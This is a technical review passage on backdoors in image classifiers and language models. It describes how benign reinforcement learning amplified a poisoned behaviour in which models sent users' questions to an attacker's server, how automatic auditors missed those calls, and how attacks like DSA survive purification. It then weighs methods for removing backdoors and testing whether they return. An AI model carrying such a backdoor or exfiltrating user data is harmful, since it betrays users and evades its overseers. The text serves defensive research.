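Backdoored behaviour clearly becomes more common during reinforcement learning when it earns a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned SFT data so that a model would occasionally forward the user's question to an attacker's server, which sent back correct answers. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard question, and only the one that uses the server is right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is about 0.06. The successful attempt scores 0.94 above that,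 so GRPO makes the model much more likely to use the server again.

Before reinforcement learning, the models used the server for at most 0.2% of questions. In Qwen3-8B, the rate on training questions stayed at zero for 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate on training questions reached about 98%. On new kinds of question, the final rates were about 20% for Qwen3-8B and about 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The training data, rewards and code were clean. Accuracy on the new questions improved, so a developer watching only the scores would have had no reason for concern.

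A version with a trigger was more selective. Haiku used the server for about 73% of new questions with the trigger and 7% of those without it. Qwen used it for about 30% and 0%, respectively.

The attack works only if the model has internet access during training, the server gives better answers than the model can, and the early poisoning is strong enough. When Lai and colleagues lowered the poison rate to 2%, the same reinforcement learning failed to strengthen the backdoor. But developers give agents internet access, so an attack success rate near zero before reinforcement learning shouldn't reassure them much.

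The server could also influence what the model learned. After the server inserted recommendations for one brand of 3D printer, Qwen mentioned that brand on 68% of 103 new questions, up from 7%, even though the model no longer needed to contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the recommendations.

Automatic reviewers were little help in catching the calls to the server. A safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, none of which contained such a call. A language model asked to audit the transcripts flagged 22, only one of them correctly. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably do better. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting what it can access, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger, because the attack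 does harm only if the agent runs the command.

### Poisoned documents and model size

Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stays about the same as models grow. Hu and colleagues found that attacks become more successful as models grow. These findings sound incompatible, but the experiments varied different things:

| Study | Poisoned documents | Clean text | Result as model size increases |
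|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Fixed | Grows with the model | About the same effect |
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed at about 100 billion tokens | Higher ASR |

If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, while extra clean text dilutes the poison, the two effects could cancel in the first study. In the second, every model had the same token budget, so only the effect of model size would appear.

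Dilution seems to be weak, which is a problem for this account. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean text for their smaller models, the attack worked about as well. In fine-tuning, they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The difficulty of the task may be the more important difference. With 250 documents, even the smallest model easily passed the threshold for writing gibberish, so size could make little difference. Running a particular command after three rounds of clean training is much harder, and a larger model may be better at retaining the rule.

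Hu and colleagues trained a few models on or near the Chinchilla amount of text. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final ASR was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results don't support a constant effect or a steady rise with model size, but each comes from a single training run, and runs vary so much that the pattern may be chance.

For this harder attack, 250 documents were not enough, and the ASR was 0.0% at all three model sizes. The main experiments used about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the largest model still wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, and on none without it. Its single-attempt rate was 0.07%, and this result again comes from a single run.

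Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because the attack success rate was still rising at their largest size, 4 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation. Frontier developers also use far more post-training, and they often add a stage of training on carefully chosen text after pretraining. These experiments did not measure how that stage affects a backdoor. It is safer for developers to assume that making a model larger will not remove the effect of the poisoned data.

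## Removing a backdoor and testing whether it is gone

Purification means changing a trained model to remove a backdoor while keeping its clean accuracy. It takes far less computation than training a new model, and someone who has only downloaded a model may have no other choice. Many methods bring the attack success rate close to zero, but that alone doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Several of these purified models relearn it after a few minutes of training on a handful of poisoned samples, whereas a clean model given the same training doesn't learn it.

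### With a small clean dataset

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. Light fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor intact, because clean examples rarely conflict with it. Later methods try to find the neurons responsible or make fine-tuning change more of the model.

Fine-Pruning, from 2018, removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive when the trigger is absent. The defender runs clean images through the network, averages each neuron's activation, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network. The method works less well when the same neurons respond to both the trigger and ordinary features.

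Two methods from 2023 change the fine-tuning instead. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This is meant to produce larger changes in the neurons that carry the backdoor. Feature shift tuning (FST) restarts the last layer from random weights and penalises it for resembling the old one:

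loss on clean data + α (w · w_old)

Here w and w_old are the new and old weights of the last layer, and the method keeps them the same length. If the old weights tied the trigger's features to the target class, the new weights have to point in a different direction. The earlier layers must then produce different features so that the network still classifies clean images correctly.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, tested FST with a clean set 2% the size of the training set, or about 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. With 5% of the data poisoned, FST cut the ASR from 100% to 5.3% for BadNets and from 100% to 2.1% for a blended trigger. It also cut the ASR from 95.4% to 3.6% for Adaptive-Blend, which evades all four clustering screens, so poison that these screens miss can still be easy to remove after training. Among the older attacks, FST did worst against WaveAttack, leaving the ASR at 13.8%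 and reducing clean accuracy from 89.1% to 74.1%.

An even smaller amount of clean data may be enough. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports effective purification with 0.1%, which would be 50 images for CIFAR-10. The method widens the gap between the scores of the backdoor class and the other classes, then prunes the channels associated with the backdoor.

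### Reconstructing what the trigger does inside the model

Ideally, a pruning method would rank each neuron by its trigger-activated change, which is its activation on an input with the trigger minus its activation on the same input without it. Calculating this change requires the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) argues that older methods fail because their substitutes for this measure often pick the wrong neurons. Its method reconstructs the change from clean images alone.

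Let z_i be the representation of clean image i in the last hidden layer, and w_k the weights of class k. For each class, the method finds the shortest vector s_k that moves every clean image into that class:

minimise ‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (z_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

With 1,000 images and ten classes, there are 9,000 conditions per class, but only the hardest image for each rival class matters, so nine are enough. With two classes, if the hardest image scores 6 higher for the other class, and the two classes' weights differ by a vector of length 2, then s_k has length 6/2 = 3. If backdoor training has moved the boundary so that the hardest image scores only 2 higher for the other class, the length drops to 1, so a class with an unusually short vector is suspect.

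The defender then fine-tunes the model to give the correct label to both z_i and z_i + s_k for the suspect class. This teaches the model to ignore the shift the trigger would cause. The method doesn't depend on whether the trigger is a patch or a warp, because, unlike Neural Cleanse, it never searches for the trigger in the image.

On a CIFAR-10 model, the reconstructed vector closely matched the real trigger-activated changes. Iwahana and colleagues also report better removal than earlier methods on three image datasets. Their argument that a trigger too small to notice in the image must cause a small change in the representation is weak, because training amplifies the trigger, as Tran and colleagues found. They argue more convincingly that backdoor training pushes the boundary of the target class towards the clean data. The method still needs one class to stand out, so an attack with many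 target classes could defeat it. The guarantee that s_k exists also doesn't hold for a 512-dimensional representation on a dataset like ImageNet, because 1,000 classes are too many.

### Planting a backdoor to remove another one

Plain fine-tuning is often a poor remedy for language models. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, fine-tuned nine backdoored models on clean data and still measured an average ASR of 73.8%. Their own method, Locphylax, starts by adding more backdoors:

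1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with two triggers of her own, both of which produce the same neutral reply. An extra penalty pulls the representations of the two triggers together.
2. The attacker's trigger now tends to produce the neutral reply too, since its representation has moved close to theirs.
3. The defender fine-tunes again on her own triggers, this time with correct answers.

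The table gives the average ASR for three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). Fine-Mixing, an older method, mixes the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
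| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Locphylax's overall average is 4.41%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of at least 28.1% over older methods, but the closest competitor, Fine-Mixing, averages 18.5% in the same results, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Fine-Mixing requires a clean version of the model, however. *Lethe* (2025) avoids this requirement by training a clean model on a small dataset and merging it with the suspect one.

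These backdoors were fairly easy to remove, since the trigger only made the model put an extra word in front of its answer to a question about sentiment. When the trigger was a sentence structure and the aim was to get harmful answers, Locphylax left an ASR of 23.1%. It reached 0% on backdoors that make the model first refuse and then comply, but that test used only 26 examples, so the true rate could be around 10%.

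Lin and colleagues also looked at which layers the backdoor depends on. In a model backdoored through preference training, disabling single attention heads in layers 5 and 11 cut the ASR by 97%. After they planted their own triggers, the same change cut it by only about 20%, and layers 4 and 7 now mattered more. They take this as evidence that the backdoors merge. It could also mean that the trigger now takes a different route and the old route is still there. A relearning test would help settle this, but they didn't run one.

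Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a single trigger with the same aim as the attacker's. To remove a jailbreak backdoor, the defender trains the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that carry the planted trigger, then to refuse 200 requests with that trigger. Examples of ordinary refusals keep the model from becoming less safe in the meantime. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the ASR for the attacker's unknown trigger fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. On Llama, fine-tuning on ordinary refusals alone left the ASR at 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers.

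This works because backdoors with the same aim change the model in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the average changes caused by two triggers had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 if the triggers were of the same kind, and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 if they were of different kinds. The researchers acknowledge that part of the similarity may come from the outputs being alike.

However, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. A planted backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with Locphylax, whose planted triggers worked even though their effect differed from the attacker's. The difference may come from Locphylax's penalty for separate representations or from the easier backdoors in its main test. Until someone compares the two methods directly, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim would do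 better to plant several backdoors with different aims.

Defenders can also plant backdoors of their own to find out which parts of a model to edit. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make synthetic backdoored variants of the suspect model, look for the changes that the variants share, and neutralise the matching components. They found that models store a backdoor's associations redundantly, which would explain why removing one component often isn't enough. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a similar pattern of changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models and suppresses whatever matches it. This did little harm to clean models, which matters when a defender isn't sure the model has a backdoor.

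### Editing or switching off an adapter

Many people download a small add-on to a language model, called an adapter, rather than a whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains an addition to it, BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 896 by 896, it has 802,816 weights, and a rank-8 adapter for it has 14,336.

Training an adapter on clean data is a poor way to remove a backdoor. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), this training suppresses the backdoor only if the update is strong enough to affect the model's decision and points mostly along the clean task's directions rather than the backdoor's. Low-rank updates are often too weak to meet the first condition.

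When the backdoor is in the adapter, the defender can edit the adapter's weights without training. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) runs 12 harmless instructions through the model with and without an added phrase and records how the adapter's output changes. For each weight matrix, it finds the direction u in which these changes vary most and removes it from the adapter's matrix B, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did with the trigger direction in image models.

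If u is (0.6, 0.8) and the adapter adds (3, 4) to a triggered input, the edit reduces that vector to zero because it lies entirely along u. If the adapter adds (5, 0) to a clean input, the edit changes that vector to (3.2, −2.4), so the edit can also worsen the model's ordinary behaviour.

The added phrase doesn't have to be the trigger. A polite ending such as a thank-you gave nearly the same direction, because B has a strongest direction of its own and amplifies whatever goes into it. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the edit cut the ASR from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 new prompts in under five seconds. It also worked on five other configurations but failed on Spark-X2.6, a 4-billion-parameter model, where the ASR fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

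However, judged by perplexity on harmless text (lower is better), the edited adapter was hardly better than no adapter. Perplexity was 23.3 after the edit, 24.6 with the whole adapter switched off, and 6.5 for a version repaired with help from a clean adapter.

Other methods choose the direction differently. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) needs no trigger either, because it relies on the observation that five backdoored adapters shifted the model's internal direction for refusing much more than a clean adapter did. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses information about the trigger. It finds that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the one for refusing, so it leaves the overlapping part unchanged. Across six attacks, it reports the lowest ASR among the methods it compares. But when Fu and Gao tried the idea on their adapter, protecting the direction that clean inputs use most, the ASR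 was still 33.5%. The backdoor and the clean task overlapped heavily because they shared only eight dimensions, and the edit left an average of 55% of the backdoor's main direction intact.

Switching the adapter off removes the backdoor completely, along with everything else the adapter learned. Someone who has to train on untrusted data can therefore confine that training to an adapter, leave the base model unchanged, and remove the adapter if a backdoor turns up later. The decoy shortcut works on the same principle.

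### Suppressed or erased

Two papers from 2024 reported that purification is often superficial. Min and colleagues, who had developed FST in 2023, fine-tuned purified image models for a few passes on a dataset with a small number of poisoned samples, and the backdoors came back. They call this the Retuning Attack. Zhu, Liang and Wu, two of whom had worked on FT-SAM in 2023, found that purified models still contained the original backdoor, and that a small change to the trigger could reactivate it without retraining. An attacker can find such a change just by querying the model.

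*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the first result with three strong purification methods. All three lowered the ASR across a range of attacks, but the Retuning Attack raised it above 80% in most cases. Clean models given the same training resisted the attack. This comparison makes the result convincing, because any model will learn a backdoor if trained on enough poisoned data.

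Fu and Gao show how much the comparison matters. They merged each repaired adapter into its base model, then attached a new adapter and trained that adapter on five poisoned samples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each pass through those samples.

| Starting model | Before | One pass | Two passes | Loss in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
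| One direction removed from both A and B | 0% | 48.7% | 100% | 1.72 |
| Adapter switched off | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Base model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

Before relearning, all five models look equally safe. After one pass, the first is clearly less safe than the others. After two passes the difference disappears, because even the never-poisoned base model has learned the backdoor. Someone who tested only after two passes, without a clean model for comparison, would wrongly conclude that switching the adapter off had no effect. Most of these figures come from 12 prompts, so 41.7% is five successes, but a repeat with 50 prompts and three random seeds gave 42.0%.

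The speed of relearning depends on how much of the trigger's effect survives the repair. When Fu and Gao removed more directions from both matrices, relearning slowed down steadily:

| Directions removed | Trigger's effect that remained | ASR after one pass | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% | 23.6 |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% | 23.7 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% | 23.9 |
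| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% | 24.0 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% | 24.1 |

ASR can therefore be 0% before relearning even when more than half of the trigger's effect remains. The adapter's overall size doesn't explain the pattern. Scrambling the columns of the poisoned B, which keeps its size but destroys its response to the trigger, made the model relearn as slowly as one never trained on the poison. However, the edits had removed six of the adapter's eight directions by the time relearning slowed to normal, so probably little that was useful remained in the adapter.

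Relearning happens only if someone trains the model on poisoned data again, so failing this test doesn't make a model dangerous by itself. But if a team keeps fine-tuning on outside data, an attacker could easily slip in five poisoned samples, and the query-based attacks don't require any further poisoning.

### A repair designed to resist relearning

Zhu and colleagues propose a method called BI-BAU to remove backdoors more thoroughly. It belongs to a family of methods that train the model on deliberately misleading images:

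minimise over the weights: loss on clean images + highest loss that a small change to the images can cause

The change that misleads a model most may be unrelated to the backdoor, in which case training on it does little to remove the backdoor and can reduce clean accuracy. To choose better changes, the researchers use a finding about catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Forgetting is worst when the two tasks are similar. The unlearning task should therefore closely resemble the backdoor task and differ as much as possible from the clean one. In practice, the altered images should contain features like the trigger's and keep their main content.

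Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, BI-BAU alternates between using the current model to estimate likely trigger-like changes to the input and updating the model so that those changes no longer work. It needs a small clean dataset. Versions of it handle unknown target classes and models that match images with captions.

Zhu and colleagues report that their method almost completely removes backdoors from a wide range of attacks, and that the attack success rate (ASR) stays low after attempts to reactivate them. Min and colleagues had earlier proposed a remedy that relies on an existing method for reconstructing triggers. Zhu and colleagues argue that this remedy works only on backdoors whose triggers that method can reconstruct.

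### An attack that clean data can't reach

Some backdoors survive purification without needing to be relearned. Wang and colleagues designed DSA, a density-aware attack, to exploit the fact that fine-tuning can correct a model only where the defender has examples. The attacker therefore places triggered images in regions where clean images are very rare.

Let ρ be the poison rate, and let r be how common clean images are at some point compared with triggered ones. If a clean model would never choose the target class there, an ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data gives that class a probability of

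1 / (1 + r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

At a poison rate of 1%, an image has a 1% probability of being poisoned if it comes from a region that contains equal shares of the clean and poisoned images. If the region's share of the clean images is a thousand times smaller than its share of the poisoned ones, the probability is 91%. Regions where clean images are rare therefore give the attacker a reliable trigger without reducing clean accuracy, and the defender's clean images provide almost no information about those regions.

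DSA trains a generator that makes a different faint change to each image, altering no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. A poison-only attacker can use it. The table shows the ASR that remained after FST:

| Poison rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| 1% | 96.7% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 60.2% | 71.3% | 31.5% |

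None of the six other attacks kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 13.8%. The abstract gives DSA's lead over the strongest of them as 50 to 85 percentage points, but in the full results it ranges from about 30 to almost 100. Pruning was no better than fine-tuning at removing the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed near 100% until Fine-Pruning had removed nearly all of the 512 filters, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too. A newer pruning method found almost no neurons to remove.

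The attack depends on a good model of the clean data. When the attacker designed the triggers with a small network instead of a larger one, the ASR after one kind of fine-tuning fell from 78.7% to 12.9%. More usefully for defenders, SampDetox, which cleans the data before training, left an ASR of only 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Images that lie far from the clean data may also be easier for a clustering screen to find, though Wang and colleagues don't report trying one. A defender who still has the dataset should screen it before relying on purification. The tests also left out BI-BAU and the reconstruction of trigger-activated changes, both of which look for the backdoor's effect rather than just training on clean images.

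### An acceptance test

A defender who knows the trigger can test a repaired model in three stages. At each stage she needs to compare it with a model that was never poisoned, ideally one with the same design and the same clean training data. *TARE* (2026) also argues for using such a model when measuring a defence's side effects. The comparison model should go through the same repair, because the repair itself can change how quickly a model learns.

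1. **After removal.** Measure the ASR, leaving out test images that already belong to the target class. Measure clean accuracy as well, class by class.
2. **After more clean fine-tuning.** Fine-tune copies of both models at several learning rates and measure the ASR again. This can catch dormant backdoors, which return after clean training.
3. **After attempted relearning.** Train fresh copies of both models on the same few poisoned samples, and record the ASR and the loss after every pass. Repeat with several random seeds, then delete the copies.

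The repaired model passes if its results at every stage fall within the normal variation between never-poisoned models. It is best to set the number of poisoned samples and the pass mark beforehand, to avoid the temptation to stop at a favourable point.

In an invented example, a company repairs a road-sign classifier whose backdoor was triggered by a sticky note, then tests it on 1,000 images containing the trigger. For the relearning stage, it mixes ten poisoned images with 1,000 clean ones.

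| Check (invented figures) | Repaired model | Never-poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| ASR after removal | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| ASR after clean fine-tuning | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| ASR after one pass of relearning | 86% | 4% |
| ASR after five passes of relearning | 99% | 97% |

The model passes the first check, since 15 successes in 1,000 and 12 in 1,000 could easily differ by chance. It passes the second for the same reason. It fails the third because a single training pass brings back its backdoor, while the other model has barely begun to learn it at that point. If the company had measured only after five passes, the two models would have looked alike. The company should try a more thorough repair or retrain the model, and keep outside data away from it in the meantime.

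### When nobody knows the trigger

Without the trigger, the defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), and all three checks need a substitute trigger. The defender can reconstruct a candidate from the model, but it may be wrong. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found that unlearning the trigger of the wrong class leaves the real backdoor's ASR intact.

A more dependable approach is to test the repair method on a known backdoor. The defender plants one in a copy of the suspect model, repairs the copy, and runs the three checks with her own trigger. She should include a difficult trigger, such as a sentence structure, since even Locphylax left 23.1% with that kind of trigger. If the method fails this test, she has no reason to trust it on an unknown backdoor. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, because a backdoor planted this late is probably easier to remove than one from the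 original training.

The suspect model's reaction to a new backdoor may also be informative. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a model with a backdoor learns another one faster than a clean model does. It compares the two models' losses at the start of training on new trigger-and-reply pairs:

flag the model if loss(clean) − loss(suspect) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the defender sets. The results of Iwahana and colleagues suggest that this works best when the new trigger resembles the hidden one. In a Llama model whose backdoor used a random string, their own made-up word got past refusals 33% of the time before they had planted it. In models whose triggers were a writing style or a sentence structure, it did so only 9% and 5% of the time. The defender should therefore try several kinds of trigger, and she needs a clean model for comparison here as well.

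If the defender still cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone, they can limit the damage it could do, for example by checking an agent's commands before they run.

### When to retrain instead

Training a new adapter on clean data is usually better than repairing a poisoned one. Fu and Gao needed about nine minutes to train one on 1,000 clean examples, and it resisted relearning better than the untouched base model did. Even 100 examples gave some resistance, with an ASR of 66.7% after two passes. Their best repair of the poisoned adapter reached 43.3% in the larger test, about the same as the clean adapter's 42.0%. But the repair took its useful directions from a clean reference adapter, and someone who already has one for the same task might as well use it.

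The same reasoning applies to any model small enough to retrain. If the defender has trusted data, she can retrain on it without having to know how deeply the backdoor is embedded. If she has only the suspect dataset, she has to screen it first, and even a few poisoned samples missed in screening can plant the backdoor again.

Most defenders can't retrain a large language model from scratch, and they couldn't check all the web text it would require. They can instead go back to the last checkpoint saved before the suspicious data entered training and repeat the later stages without that data. This works only if they know when the data entered and have kept the checkpoint. If the pretraining text may have been poisoned, there is often no safe checkpoint to return to, and the best they can do is a repair that passes all three checks.
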